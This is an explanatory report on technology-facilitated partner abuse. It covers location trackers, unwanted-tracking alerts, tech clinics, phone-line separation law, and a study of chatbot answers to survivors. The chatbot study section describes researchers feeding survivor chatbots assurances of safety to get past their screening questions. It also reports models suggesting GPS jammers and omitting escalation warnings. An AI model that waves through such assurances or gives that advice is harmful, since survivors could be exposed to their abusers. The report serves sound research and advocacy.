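He would gain more from learning that his comment about the shoes revealed his access, because he could then keep reading and stop commenting. But an assistant can hardly leave this out of an answer to Denise, because she found the tablet by comparing what he knew with where that information was stored. It also isn't hard for him to work out alone. If he sends such messages to frighten her, keeping quiet would also mean he could no longer frighten her that way.

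The possibility that a survivor has a second email account or borrows a phone is more sensitive. Knowing about it wouldn't get Carl into the new account, but it might lead him to search Denise's bag or question her sister. NNEDV and BCSTH already publish advice about using another account or phone, so an assistant that repeats it in general terms adds little to what he could find himself. He would learn much more from details about where Denise keeps the second phone or whose phone she uses, and she can get help without giving them.

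The same is true of resets. Denise needs to know that a reset can fail on a rooted phone, so she doesn't trust it too much. That fact gives Carl a hint, but to use it he would have to know which product survives a reset and how to install it. Neither detail would help Denise decide whether to replace her phone.

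## How can a survivor find a tracking device or leave without being followed?

An abuser can hide a tracking device in a survivor's car or her child's bag and follow her without touching her phone or accounts. Her chances of finding it depend largely on how it sends its position, because phones scan for only some kinds of tracker.

### How trackers send a position

A Bluetooth tag, such as Apple's AirTag, is a small battery-powered device for finding lost keys or luggage. It has no internet connection and can't determine its own location. Delano, Lowell and Prabhu (2026), in *DULT Threat Model*, explain that it relies on other people's phones. When a tag is away from its owner, it broadcasts a short radio signal. Passing phones in the same network pick up the signal and report their own location at that moment. The owner can then look up the tag's last reported location.

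If a man hides a tag in his former wife's bag, the phones of strangers on her bus will send him her location without their owners knowing. Her own phone may send it too. Tracking her this way requires many phones nearby, so he may get no updates while she drives along an empty road and then several when she reaches a town.

A GPS tracker works out its own position from satellite signals and can send it over the mobile network, so it doesn't need anyone else's phone. For *Sneaky Spy Devices and Defective Detectors* (2023), Ceccio, Stephenson and colleagues walked and drove a 2.1-mile route with an AirTag, a Tile tag and a GPS tracker. The GPS tracker recorded its position more accurately and more often, but the tags still recorded enough to reconstruct the route.

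Phones already scan for Bluetooth signals, so they can warn people about Bluetooth tags. A GPS tracker with a mobile connection doesn't need to send Bluetooth signals. Its mobile signals are hard to find because it sends little data at a time and may use any of a wide range of frequencies. A survivor who gets no alert could therefore still have a GPS tracker in her car.

Phones don't alert people to every tracker, and a survivor who doesn't know this might take the lack of an alert to mean she isn't being tracked and drive to a refuge with a tracker in the car. An abuser could use the same information to choose a tracker, but abusers can also learn what they need from sellers. Ceccio and colleagues found a product titled "GPS Tracking Device for Cheating Spouse Boyfriend" on a mainstream shopping site. An assistant can explain the gap in phone alerts without comparing models or battery lives,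 which a survivor doesn't need to know.

### What an alert does

A tag's identifying code normally changes at intervals so that nobody can follow the tag's owner by listening for it. Kumar, Raymaker and Specter, in *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol*, explain that Apple's and Google's systems stop changing the code once a tag is away from its owner. Another person's phone can then recognise the tag, and if the tag stays with that phone for a suspiciously long time and distance, the phone shows an unwanted-tracking alert.

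iPhones could already warn people about AirTags when Apple (2024) announced, together with Google, alerts that work on both companies' phones. These also cover other makers' tags if the tags follow a shared specification. They need iOS 17.5 or later on an iPhone, or Android 6.0 or later. According to Apple's *Detect unwanted trackers*, an iPhone user must also have Bluetooth, location services and tracking notifications switched on, and airplane mode off. A survivor who switches off Bluetooth and location services to stop her husband following her phone will therefore switch off the alerts as well.

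She can use an iPhone alert to make the tag play a sound or, with some tags, to get directions to it. Anyone else in the room will hear the sound, so she may want to wait until she is away from the abuser. If neither method works, Apple suggests searching places she doesn't often check, such as her vehicle, a jacket pocket or the outer compartment of a bag.

When she finds the tag, she can hold the top of her phone near it to open a web page showing its serial number and either the last four digits of the owner's phone number or a partly hidden email address. Four digits are enough to recognise a former partner's number but reveal little about a stranger who has lost his keys. Delano and colleagues recommend showing no more than two. That would protect strangers better, but a match would be less conclusive, because about one phone number in 100 ends in the same two digits, compared with one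 in 10,000 for four.

Apple advises people to think about their safety before changing anything, and to take a screenshot of the owner's details before disabling the tag. Once a survivor disables it, the owner stops getting location updates and may guess why. Google tells people to leave a tracker on if they think disabling it could be unsafe, though the abuser can then keep following its location.

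Android users can also look for tags without waiting for an alert. Google's *3 ways unknown tracker alerts on Android help keep you safe* describes a manual scan that takes about ten seconds and lists nearby tags separated from their owners. If a survivor runs the scan at home while the abuser is in the next room, it may miss a tag that it would find at her workplace.

Google's *New features in Android to help you stay safe* (2024) announced that users can pause their phone's location updates for up to 24 hours, so that a tag the phone has detected can't use them. However, SlashGear's *Android's New Features Help Stop Unwanted Bluetooth Trackers* notes that the owner can still locate the tag. Other people's phones continue to report its location, so the pause will help a survivor more on a deserted road than on a crowded train.

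### An unfinished standard

The shared specification is not yet a finished internet standard. Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues (2026), who work at Apple and Google, renewed the draft, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers*, in June 2026. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is using an earlier version as the basis for a common protocol that would cover tags, the phones that detect them and the networks that report their location.

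The group's analysis of how people misuse tags, by Delano and colleagues, was still a draft in August 2026. One of its three authors, Lowell, works for NNEDV. The technical documents seem to be moving more slowly. In April 2026, the IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* page listed the drafts on tags and on finding them as expired. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, so this doesn't mean the group has abandoned the work.

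Each manufacturer currently decides how to prevent unwanted tracking, so a survivor's protection depends partly on which brand of tag the abuser bought. Kumar and colleagues compared the main systems and found that Apple, Google and Samsung phones all search for unfamiliar tags automatically, although Samsung's own system works only on Samsung phones. With Tile, the survivor has to start a scan in Tile's app. They also cite two earlier studies that judged Tile's scan inadequate.

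The comparison covers what each system is designed to do, not how long a stalked person waits for an alert or how many never get one. Other researchers have found ways around Apple's alerts, and Ceccio and colleagues report that online sellers have offered AirTags with the speaker silenced. A tag may therefore be nearby even if a survivor hears nothing.

### The thief and the stalked person

When an abuser hides a tag in a survivor's car, her phone picks up an unfamiliar tag that is away from its owner and moving with the phone. A thief's phone picks up the same thing when he steals a bicycle with a tag on it. The phone has no way to distinguish the two situations, so an alert that helps a survivor find a hidden tag will also help a thief find the one on the bicycle.

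Tile, owned by the family-tracking company Life360, chose to protect owners against theft. It told Gizmodo that automatic notifications "can communicate to thieves that a tracker is on the stolen item". People who suspected a Tile was following them could still search for it with Scan and Secure in Tile's app. In 2023, Tile introduced Anti-Theft Mode, which hides an owner's tags from that scan.

To turn on Tile's Anti-Theft Mode, the owner must be an adult and provide a government-issued ID and a live selfie. The mode hides every Tile on the account, according to Life360's *Tile Anti-Theft Mode* help page, so an owner can't limit it to, say, a bicycle. Life360 asks owners to verify their identity again after 11 months. Owners can turn the mode off at any time, and Life360 deletes their data 30 days later.

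Owners also agree that Life360 may give their personal information to the police in a stalking investigation, even without a subpoena. The company says it will impose a $1 million fine on anyone convicted of using a Tile to track a person illegally. Life360 still offered the mode in June 2026.

In *Fines as a Security System*, Schneier describes the trade-off as making silent stalking easier while raising the penalty for it. But a penalty deters a stalker only if he thinks he may have to pay it, and hiding the tag makes it less likely that he will. If, for illustration, one stalker in 10,000 paid the $1 million, the average cost to each would be $100, though nobody has published the real rate of payment. A man already willing to break a restraining order may not make that calculation at all.

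Identity checks are also better suited to stalking by strangers. A survivor can usually guess who might be following her but doesn't know there's a tag in her car. The checks could help her later in court, where abusers often claim that someone else was responsible, as Stephenson and colleagues heard in Wisconsin. But she has to find the tag first, and the mode makes that harder.

Life360 replies that other companies' anti-stalking features make tags useless against theft and leave victims to protect themselves from stalking. It wants a law requiring owners to register small trackers under their real names, and a ban on devices marketed for tracking people secretly. A ban could remove a tracker marketed for "Cheating Spouse Boyfriend", but not an ordinary tag sold for finding keys. Registration would cover both, but it would help a survivor only after she had found the tracker.

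Anti-Theft Mode has technical problems too. Kumar and colleagues found that a skilled person could still detect the hidden tags, so the mode gives up some protection against stalkers without fully protecting owners against thieves. They also found that someone could make an innocent owner look like a stalker, which weakens the evidence the identity checks are meant to provide. They say it is unclear whether Life360 could enforce the fine. The company acknowledged the flaws but stopped replying to the researchers in February 2025.

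### How long should a phone wait?

A phone that alerted its owner as soon as it detected an unfamiliar tag would do so on most train journeys, because other passengers have tags in their luggage. Delano and colleagues warn that repeated false alarms may lead people to stop taking alerts seriously. Waiting until the tag has travelled some distance with the phone avoids many false alarms, but gives a stalker more time to follow someone before the alert.

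The harm from a delayed alert depends on what the abuser wants to know. An alert after a few hours will let a woman stop most of the tracking if he wants to follow her daily routine. But if he wants her new address, he needs to track only one journey, and the alert may come after she has driven there.

Engadget's *How to know if an AirTag is tracking you* describes a similar delay in Tracker Detect, Apple's scanning app for Android. A user can make an AirTag play a sound only after it has been with them for at least ten minutes. Google said in December 2024 that its alerts had become faster and more frequent. Apple doesn't say in its guide how long an iPhone waits before showing an alert. A survivor who is about to leave can't count on an alert arriving in time, so she should scan and search before she sets off.

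### Detectors that don't detect

A survivor who worries that her phone might miss a tracker may buy a detector. In July 2022, Ceccio and colleagues spent seven days searching five large US retailers, including Amazon and Walmart, for products that an abuser or a survivor might look for. They found 2,228 devices suitable for covert spying and studied 163 of them closely. About half cost around $30 or less.

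Sellers advertised most of the 59 location trackers in this group for respectable uses, including 26 for protecting vehicles and 15 for protecting children. They advertised eight for catching an unfaithful partner. A tracker meant to foil a car thief has to be easy to hide, which also makes it useful to a stalker. Customers wrote openly about using such products on partners. One reviewer wrote of "tracking my husband", and most reviews that mentioned spying on a partner were positive.

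The researchers then tested 11 phone apps and one handheld detector. They chose that detector because 40 of the products on sale appeared to be the same device under different brand names. In a room with as little other technology as possible, they took readings 1, 5 and 10 feet from each of six devices, including a tag and a GPS tracker with a mobile connection.

| Detection method | What it is supposed to pick up | What happened |
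|---|---|---|
| Magnetic sensor in a phone | Metal or magnets in a hidden device | Clear reaction only within about 2 cm; apps nearly always warned of high radiation |
| Radio scanner in the handheld detector | Signals from a device that is transmitting | Some response, but readings changed with its position in the room |
| Magnetic sensor in the handheld detector | Magnets | Reaction only within about an inch |
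| Infrared lens finder in the handheld detector | Light reflected by a camera lens | Many false alarms from other shiny, curved objects |

Ceccio and colleagues call these tools "all but useless". They also tried two research prototypes. One asks the user to alternate between standing still and doing jumping jacks while it looks for a camera that responds to the movement. Both prototypes detected a camera that was sending video over Wi-Fi, but they can't find one that only stores its recordings, and neither looks for location trackers.

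The test excluded detectors that cost more than $100, the building may have had more radio interference than a home, and products may have improved since 2022. Even so, the apps failed in a room chosen to make detection easy, and they would probably do worse in a car full of metal and electronics. A detector that always warns of danger could frighten a survivor who isn't being tracked, while one that misses a tracker could persuade a survivor that it is safe to drive to her new home.

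### Searching by hand

Ceccio and colleagues concluded that no existing technique could detect and locate a GPS tracker with a mobile connection, so the remaining option is to search by hand. Ashley, a survivor in North Carolina, said on WUNC's public radio podcast *Tracked* that she took her car to a dealership because something felt wrong. Staff told her they had done such checks before and never found anything, but they found one tracker inside her car and another underneath.

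Ashley's account shows why a search shouldn't stop at the first device. Delano and colleagues also warn that an abuser may use several tags, and that finding one can make a person think the problem is over. A search by a mechanic costs money, and a survivor may have to explain the bill or the missing car to a partner who watches her spending. If the mechanic finds nothing, that is less reassuring if he didn't know what to look for.

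Apple tells people who feel unsafe to contact the police, who can ask the company for information about an AirTag. Some survivors get little help from the police. Ashley, one survivor, says that when she reported a listening device under her bed, an officer told her, "Try to get him to hit you, and then we can do more."

An abuser may also be using spyware rather than a physical tracker. The woman Evans interviewed had thought she must have been "microchipped" before she learned of the spyware.

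### Leaving without being located

Kathryn Kosmides, another survivor on the WUNC podcast, calls leaving "often the most dangerous time". Co-workers helped her get away by offering her places to stay. She moved to another apartment, got rid of her devices and tried to change her passwords. Her former partner still knew where she was because he had access to all her calendars.

A survivor therefore has to think about everything she takes with her, including accounts. A phone the abuser has never handled, with new accounts and nothing restored from an old backup, deals with part of the problem. Devices she leaves behind can still cause trouble, as Mina, a survivor whom Refuge described, found with her smartwatch. If a survivor has tags on her own keys or luggage, she also needs to know who can sign in to the account that shows their location, because her phone may not warn her about tags that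 belong to her.

Children's belongings are easy to overlook in a search. Delano and colleagues note that a child may not understand an alert and a parent may not think to look in a school bag. The bag may also travel between the parents' homes every week, so someone could add a tracker after a search finds nothing.

Denise, the invented survivor in Wisconsin, is about to move to an address that her former husband, Carl, doesn't know. Suppose she picks up their son from school after his weekend with Carl, runs a scan and finds a tracking tag in the boy's bag. Carl may have put it there so that the boy wouldn't lose the bag, but it could still show Carl her new address on the first night.

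Denise is moving in two weeks, and if she disables the tag now, Carl may notice before she leaves. She and her advocate decide to leave the bag at her sister's house, which Carl already knows about, and have her son take a different bag to the new flat. She photographs the tag and its serial number in case she needs the photos in court.

She also has a garage check her car before the move, because a tracker found afterwards could already have shown Carl her new address. If the garage finds a GPS tracker, removing it could alert him, just as disabling the tag could. She could leave the tracker in place, travel to the new address in her sister's car and decide later what to do with her own.

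Paperwork could also reveal her address. Many US states, including Wisconsin, run address confidentiality programmes for people at risk from an abuser. A participant gets a substitute address to give to public agencies, and the programme forwards her mail. The programme works best if she joins before her new address gets into public records. It won't remove an address that is already public or stop a friend from mentioning where she lives.

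The order of these steps depends on what the abuser is likely to do. A survivor who still lives with him may be safer changing nothing until the day she leaves. One who has already left and finds a tag on the way to her new home may need to stop somewhere public and call for help before going further. Neither she nor an advocate can be certain how he will react, but an advocate can help her plan for more than one reaction.

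### Who else may want this advice

Someone avoiding a court order, or a parent planning to unlawfully take a child from the other parent, may also want a phone with no links to an old account and a car without a tracker. Either could leave this out when asking how to move without an ex finding out.

General advice on leaving is less useful when a court is looking for the survivor than when a former partner is. Carl, as a former partner, relies on a tag, a shared account or something a friend lets slip. A court or the police may be able to get records from a phone company, a bank or an employer, and a new email account won't prevent that. Many address confidentiality programmes also accept legal papers on participants' behalf, so a court can still reach someone who joins one.

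An abuser looking for a survivor also gains little from this advice, because knowing that she may have a substitute address doesn't tell him where she is. Advice on finding someone who has moved would be much more dangerous, even though it concerns the same phones, cars and records.

Cases involving children are harder because a court order may also bind the survivor. If Carl has a right to see their son, Denise may have to notify him or the court before she moves, even though she has good reason to keep her address secret. Leaving without notice could count against her in a custody case. Before the move, she needs a lawyer's advice as well as a search of the car. A parent who wasn't escaping abuse would need the same legal advice.

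## How do clinics, hotlines and companies help people whose story they cannot check?

Like AI assistants, advocates and customer support agents often can't tell whether someone's story is true. But unlike an assistant that sees one message, they may be able to look at the person's phone or talk to a colleague who knows the case. They can also limit what someone gains by lying.

### Inside a tech clinic

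At a tech clinic, trained volunteers or staff help survivors check and secure their devices and accounts. Havron, Freed and colleagues set one up at New York City's Family Justice Centers and describe it in *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (2019). They tried out the procedure in 14 focus groups with 56 professionals before they saw any clients.

A case manager or other professional refers each client. Two or three researchers then meet her in a private room for 30 minutes to two hours, and begin by asking what worries her most. She leads the conversation, and they use a questionnaire to make sure it covers passwords, phone plans and children's devices. They also draw a diagram linking people, devices and accounts, which might show that a child's tablet gives the father a way into the mother's account. Then they scan her phone for risky apps and go through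 her security settings with her.

If they find a problem, they don't fix it until the client and a professional who knows her history have considered what the abuser would notice, what information he would lose and what he might do about it. One paralegal could think of cases where it would be "advantageous to leave the spyware on". Many clients therefore went home with their devices unchanged.

The client makes the final decision. *Is my phone hacked?* (Freed, Havron and colleagues, 2019) analyses consultations with 31 survivors from the same trial. Consultants explained what a new password would do, but avoided telling clients they should change it. One woman wanted to change everything that day, although she expected her abuser to be angry, and the consultants helped her. Another kept a cloud account that her abuser could open through her child's iPad, because she would have lost hundreds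 of dollars' worth of music by switching to a new one.

### What the consultants found

Havron and colleagues saw 44 clients, who brought 105 devices, and found a security problem for 23 of the clients. Fourteen clients had passwords that the abuser knew or could guess, and 12 had accounts that listed a device they didn't recognise or knew to be the abuser's. Four were on a phone plan that the abuser shared or paid for, and only three had possible spyware.

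The scanner flagged 79 apps. Of these, 18 were false alarms and 61 were dual-use apps. Clients recognised all but one of the dual-use apps. That one, which can turn a phone into a home surveillance camera, counted as one of the three cases of possible spyware. The other two were browser extensions that the consultants found by checking laptops by hand.

Talking to clients also showed why some of their precautions had failed. Three clients kept lists of their passwords in files that automatically synced to a cloud account the abuser could probably open. Advice to choose a stronger password wouldn't have helped, because he could have read the new one too.

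These figures don't show how common each problem is among survivors. All but one client had left the abuser, and many had reset or replaced their devices, which would have removed most spyware. The researchers usually couldn't prove that the abuser had used the weakness they found. They heard of no client who suffered retaliation because of a consultation, but they didn't measure whether clients were safer months later.

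The consultants found nothing in 19 clients' cases, and many of those clients were relieved. Two others had problems that nobody could explain. A client who got no explanation told them that "it doesn't make my experience any less real".

### What a referral filters

Havron and colleagues chose referrals mainly so that each client would have someone to help with safety planning. They didn't test how well referrals keep abusers out. An abuser would have to become a client of a centre and convince a professional there, which probably deters some. If he succeeded, the consultants would check devices that he could already unlock, though one might be his partner's phone.

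An abuser might learn more by volunteering as a consultant. Every client in the trial unlocked and handed over her devices without hesitation because she trusted the centre that had sent her. Havron and colleagues therefore want clinics to screen volunteers, and suggest starting with the checks that advocacy groups already use.

Requiring a referral also excludes survivors who have no contact with a support service. When Freed and colleagues began to get requests from people who weren't clients of the centres, they referred them there. They acknowledge that some survivors may never reach the clinic this way, and that many still live with their abuser. Gupta, Walsh and colleagues (2024) report in *I really just leaned on my community for support* that most survivors can't get tailored help of this kind or don't know about it.

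Working remotely would let a clinic reach people further away, but a consultant on the phone can't see whether the abuser is in the room. In *A Digital Safety Dilemma*, Tseng, Freed and colleagues analysed 24 remote consultations during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that it was hard to keep the consultations safe and to judge a device's security from a distance.

Survivors can call a hotline without a referral. A hotline worker doesn't control anyone's phone or email, so a caller who lies can get advice but not access to an account. Calling can be risky if the abuser sees the phone bill. *Supporting Survivors of Domestic and Sexual Violence* (2023), an order from the US communications regulator, the FCC, requires phone companies to leave calls and texts to listed hotlines out of the logs that customers see. The number can still appear in the phone's own call history.

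### When the helper is a support agent

Some survivors ask the company that makes their antivirus software for help. Zou, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Computer Security Customer Support in Helping Survivors*, searched 18,900 support records from one large security company. They found 53 in which the customer clearly identified a current or former partner as the attacker. The true number may be higher, because they searched by keyword and many customers don't say who is attacking them.

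Agents mostly treated these cases as technical faults. One customer wrote that an ex-husband kept getting the passwords to her accounts despite a restraining order and several new phones. The agent recommended a product. When she said the problem had almost driven her to suicide, the agent told her not to worry about her devices if she had the product installed.

Zou and colleagues showed this and two similar chats to 17 professionals who work with survivors. The professionals wanted agents to admit what the software can't do, and to ask whether the customer is safe and on a secure line. Several also recommended checking the customer's identity, in case an abuser is posing as the survivor to get into her account. An agent might ask for an email address, a phone number or details of earlier calls. But a partner may know all of these, and the professionals acknowledged that such checks can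 go wrong.

The researchers then put the professionals' advice to 11 people who work in or with customer support at four security companies. The professionals saw no need for an agent to confirm that a customer is being abused before offering a hotline number, because a customer who doesn't want the number can ignore it. But some support staff wanted more certainty, and one suggested asking customers for examples of how someone had victimised them. Zou and colleagues warn that such questions could cause further trauma. A director felt that agents should focus on the product: "It's best not to take sides and just stay neutral."

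The professionals have the better argument about hotline numbers, because giving one to a person who isn't a survivor does almost no harm and doesn't accuse anyone. Their argument doesn't extend to resetting a password, because an agent who believes the wrong person could lock a survivor out of her email and let her abuser read it. An agent can offer both callers a hotline number and still require an identity check before changing the account.

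Agents may also have too little time for safety planning. One of the support staff doubted anyone could do it in under an hour. A director at another company suggested sending the customer to a specialist organisation first, then helping her remove the app once she has a plan. The professionals would also like companies to have a dedicated team for these cases, but support staff worried about the cost. All four companies had already joined the Coalition Against Stalkerware, which brings together security firms and advocacy groups, so other companies may be less willing to take such steps.

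### What specialists publish

An organisation that publishes advice on a public website has to assume that some abusers will read it. The guides from NNEDV's Safety Net project, which specialises in technology and abuse, cover the signs of stalkerware and the risks of removing it, and the Coalition Against Stalkerware gives the public similar advice. The guides leave out instructions for installing a particular product or keeping it hidden, which none of this advice requires.

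Havron and colleagues decided to publish their questionnaire, their guides to checking settings and their scanner, but to keep private the list of apps the scanner looks for, because spyware makers could use it to avoid detection. People who help victims can ask for the list. It is easier to check that an organisation runs a clinic than to check one person's account of a marriage.

They were more open about whether an abuser could find out that someone had scanned a phone. They tested six spyware apps and reported that five gave the abuser no way to tell. The sixth could make a technically skilled abuser suspicious, but it offered no proof. Clinics need this result to judge whether scanning is safe, though publishing it might also encourage spyware makers to look for ways to detect scans.

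General advice can be hard for a survivor to apply to her own phone. Zou and colleagues note that guides from support organisations are often out of date or short on detail, and earlier research found that survivors may struggle to use them alone. Freed and colleagues analysed consultations with 31 clients. None of the clients had known that they could see which devices were signed in to their accounts, although Apple, Google and others already offered this.

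### Proof on paper

Phone companies have to do more than give general advice when a survivor wants to leave a plan in her abuser's name. They have to change a contract, and the person who signed it may object. The Safe Connections Act requires US companies to make the change anyway in certain cases. JSI's *Safe Connections Act*, a notice from a telecoms consultancy, gives 15 July 2024 as the date the Act's rules on separating lines took effect.

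A survivor can ask the company to take her own line off the plan, along with the lines of people in her care, or to remove the abuser's line instead. She must be at least 18, identify the lines and name the abuser. She also needs one of two kinds of proof:

- a signed affidavit from a licensed health professional or social worker, a victim services provider or a court employee;
- an official record of the abuse, such as a police report, charging document or restraining order.

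No conviction is required, and the document can be years old. The company must act within two business days of receiving a complete request. It may check whether the document comes from a real organisation and whether the names match its records, and it may refuse a request it reasonably believes is fraudulent. To protect survivors' privacy, the FCC forbids companies from contacting whoever issued the document.

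Suppose the invented survivor Denise still has a phone line on a plan in Carl's name. She can ask to have it separated without waiting for a restraining order, because her advocate can sign an affidavit. But according to AT&T's *Understanding the Safe Connections Act* (2024), the account holder gets an alert when a line is separated, though not before. If Carl's plan is with AT&T, he could find out within two days of her request. If she waits until after she moves, he may be able to use the plan to find her new address. She could leave the phone at her sister's while she moves and make the request from there.

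The affidavit works much like a clinic referral, because someone who knows the survivor vouches for her. It doesn't help a woman who has told no professional about the abuse. Even people who go to the police don't always get a report. One client told Freed and colleagues that officers wouldn't file one about messages from disguised numbers because she couldn't prove that her abuser had sent them. She already had an order of protection, which would count as proof under the act, but another survivor might have neither an order nor a police report.

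Several organisations asked the FCC to let survivors certify in writing that they had suffered abuse. The regulator accepted that some survivors would struggle to get documents, but concluded that Congress had ruled out self-certification. New York already allowed it under a similar state law, and the federal act leaves less demanding state rules in place. The FCC allowed survivors who want help with phone bills to self-certify financial hardship, however. But it says a survivor must also have requested a line separation to get that help, so she still needs proof of the abuse.

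Companies may ask for other information too. According to Boost Mobile's *Safe Connections Act Public Notice*, survivors will need the account owner's contact details and an email address unconnected to the abuser. A survivor whose only email account is on a shared tablet would first have to open a new one.

An abuser might try to use the law himself. It covers alleged abuse, so Carl could make a false police report about Denise and ask the company to remove her line from his plan. She would then have to arrange and pay for her own service, perhaps at short notice. But the separation wouldn't give him her messages or location, and he could no longer learn anything about her through the plan.

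### Cars that report to someone else

Many new cars come with an app that shows where the car is and can lock it remotely. Carmakers have refused to cut off an abuser's access on the grounds that the account was his. The New York Times reported in December 2023 on a woman in Louisiana who had a restraining order against her husband and a court's permission for sole use of the car. Mercedes-Benz told her that her husband was the customer, because the loan and title were in his name, and could keep his access.

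She had documents that many survivors lack, but the company based its decision on who owned the car. The Safe Connections Act avoids this problem for phones by not requiring the contract holder's consent. California's SB 1394, passed in 2024, requires carmakers to have a process for ending another person's remote access and to act within two business days. The driver still has to provide paperwork, such as a restraining order or proof that she is entitled to the car.

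### How the methods compare

| Method | What a survivor has to provide | What an abuser could gain by lying | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published guide | Nothing, but she needs a safe device | General knowledge of what she may check | Anyone who finds it |
| Hotline | A description of the problem, and a safe time to call | Advice and referrals | Anyone who can call |
| Customer support | Details that identify her as the customer | Control of her account, if the identity check fails | The company's customers |
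| Tech clinic | A referral, her devices and up to two hours | A check of devices he can already unlock | Few people; the New York trial saw 44 in six months |
| Separating a phone line | An affidavit or official record of abuse | Disruption to her phone service | Adults on a shared US plan who have proof |

The strictest checks make the most sense where a lie could give an abuser control of an account. An AI assistant that only answers questions is most like a published guide, although it can adapt its answers to what someone tells it. If it required proof of abuse before explaining how to check for unfamiliar devices, it would turn away many survivors and keep little information from abusers. Identity checks by AI companies would not solve the main problem, because an abuser can prove his name without revealing what he plans to do.

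A woman who still lives with her abuser and has told nobody would probably get no help from the clinic or the phone company. She could read a guide or call a hotline if she had a safe phone and some time alone. A hotline worker could put her in touch with an advocate, who could then refer her to a clinic or sign the affidavit.

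## How good are the answers that chatbots give survivors?

A survivor who can't reach a clinic or an advocate may still be able to ask a chatbot, at any hour and without telling anyone she knows. In tests, most chatbots have given relevant answers to survivors' questions. But they have often not mentioned how the abuser might react, and have sometimes recommended steps that could alert him.

### A test with survivors' questions

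Prakash and colleagues first took or adapted 431 questions from earlier research. Some were survivors' own words from interviews, and others were descriptions of abuse that the team reworded as questions. A search of Reddit and Quora for similar questions added 752 more. The team kept the 385 that involved a partner, concerned technology-facilitated abuse and asked for technical help.

They drew 193 of these questions, choosing up to four at random for each combination of a type of abuse and a means of carrying it out. They had flagged 54 of the 193 as potentially adversarial, so the quality ratings cover the other 139. Sampling this way gives a rare combination about as much weight as a common one. The results therefore show how well chatbots answer questions about a wide range of abuse, but not how often a typical survivor gets a bad answer.

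The team tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots for survivors of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Ruth, which the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends, is built on Claude, and Aimee is built on GPT. Experts rated GPT-4o's answers to all 139 questions, but only 43 answers from each of the other three, because by then they were finding no new kinds of error. More than half of the 268 rated answers came from GPT-4o.

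The researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude a prompt that few survivors would write. It described the model as a technology expert and advocate who put victims' safety first, and the asker as a victim of partner abuse. The researchers used this prompt because, in early trials, answers to simpler prompts had often neglected safety. A survivor who types only her question may get a worse answer than the models gave in the study.

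The chatbots Ruth and Aimee sometimes ask standard questions before answering. To get past these, the researchers told both chatbots that the asker was currently safe and that guidance "will not put me at risk". They also told Ruth that nobody could monitor the asker's device. These assurances gave the chatbots less reason to warn about danger, so the study is weak evidence on whether survivor chatbots are less safe than general ones.

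Each chatbot answered each question once, with no follow-up. In ordinary use, a survivor could explain that her husband lives with her or ask what he would notice, and the next answer might be better.

Two researchers checked the answers against guidance from organisations such as NNEDV and, for questions about a particular product, the maker's documentation. They rated accuracy and completeness on three-point scales and marked each answer safe or not safe. On a trial set of 30 answers, their ratings for completeness and safety agreed well. Both rated all 30 answers completely accurate, so the trial couldn't test how well they agreed on what counts as an inaccuracy. They later found inaccuracies in 44 to 62 per cent of answers, depending on the chatbot.

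### What the experts marked down

The experts rated 86 per cent of the 268 answers imperfect, meaning that they fell short on at least one of accuracy, completeness and safety. Prakash and colleagues report that 81 per cent were inaccurate, ineffective or incomplete, and that 60 per cent left out an important safety warning. The share of answers that experts marked unsafe ranged from 54 per cent for GPT-4o to 74 per cent for Aimee.

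The experts usually marked an answer "unsafe" because it lacked a warning. Suppose Denise, the invented survivor in Wisconsin, had asked how to remove an old tablet from her account, and a chatbot had correctly told her to sign the tablet out and change her password. If the answer hadn't mentioned that Carl might notice, the experts would probably have marked it unsafe, and by following it Denise might have alerted him two weeks before she moved.

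The researchers found 45 recurring faults. The table gives the most frequent ones, and a single answer could have several.

| Rating | Fault | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | Recommended a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment | 21 |
| | Recommended securing the Wi-Fi when the abuser lived in the home, or against spyware | 19 |
| | Recommended new passwords to stop online harassment | 16 |
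| | Recommended radio-frequency detectors for finding hidden devices | 11 |
| | Gave false signs of spyware, such as static on calls | 10 |
| Incomplete | Didn't suggest avoiding the compromised device, car or account | 50 |
| | Didn't say that spyware can survive a factory reset | 49 |
| | Didn't mention banking apps as a check for a rooted or jailbroken phone | 47 |
| | Didn't suggest keeping the phone or account as evidence | 46 |
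| | Didn't explain how to restore a backup safely | 33 |
| Unsafe | Didn't warn against tipping off the abuser while collecting evidence | 88 |
| | Didn't warn that changes could lead to escalation | 80 |
| | Didn't warn about acting while spyware or cameras might be recording | 33 |
| | Didn't warn about the risks of setting up a new phone or account | 22 |

Some of these standards are demanding. Few people outside a tech clinic would know to mention banking apps, and an answer that leaves them out can still help a survivor check her phone. The missing warnings about escalation are harder to excuse. GPT-4o accounted for 48 of the 80 omissions, even though its prompt said that the asker was a victim and that her safety came first.

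Several faults arose because models gave general security advice without considering how the abuser was getting his information. In response to more than 60 per cent of the questions that involved a shared cloud account, GPT-4o suggested looking for spyware, although removing spyware wouldn't end the abuser's access to the account. In reply to someone whose former partner had posted a sexual video of her, models suggested changing passwords. In 13 cases they failed to mention StopNCII.org, which creates a digital fingerprint of an intimate image so that participating platforms can find and remove copies.

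None of the chatbots mentioned that an abuser's unusually detailed knowledge of a survivor's phone activity can be a sign of spyware. The experts counted this omission 21 times, although NNEDV recommends starting from what the abuser seems to know.

A few suggestions could have caused new problems. GPT-4o, Ruth and Aimee suggested GPS jammers or apps that fake a phone's location five times in total. Jammers are illegal in the United States, but Aimee's answer described them only as "not always legal". Apps that fake a location can change settings that are hard to restore.

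Chatbots show many of the same weaknesses when they answer security questions unrelated to abuse. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* describes a separate study by Prakash and other researchers of answers to 900 such questions. They found outdated guidance, inaccurate steps and too many recommendations to use security products. The advice to use a VPN may therefore come from a general tendency that does more harm when the attacker is a partner.

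### What survivors thought of the answers

Prakash and colleagues also asked survivors whether they could act on the advice. They screened 1,133 people on Prolific, a website for paid research studies, without mentioning partner abuse. They found 141 who had experienced TFA, and 114 of them completed the main survey with usable responses. Each person rated five answers for how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be.

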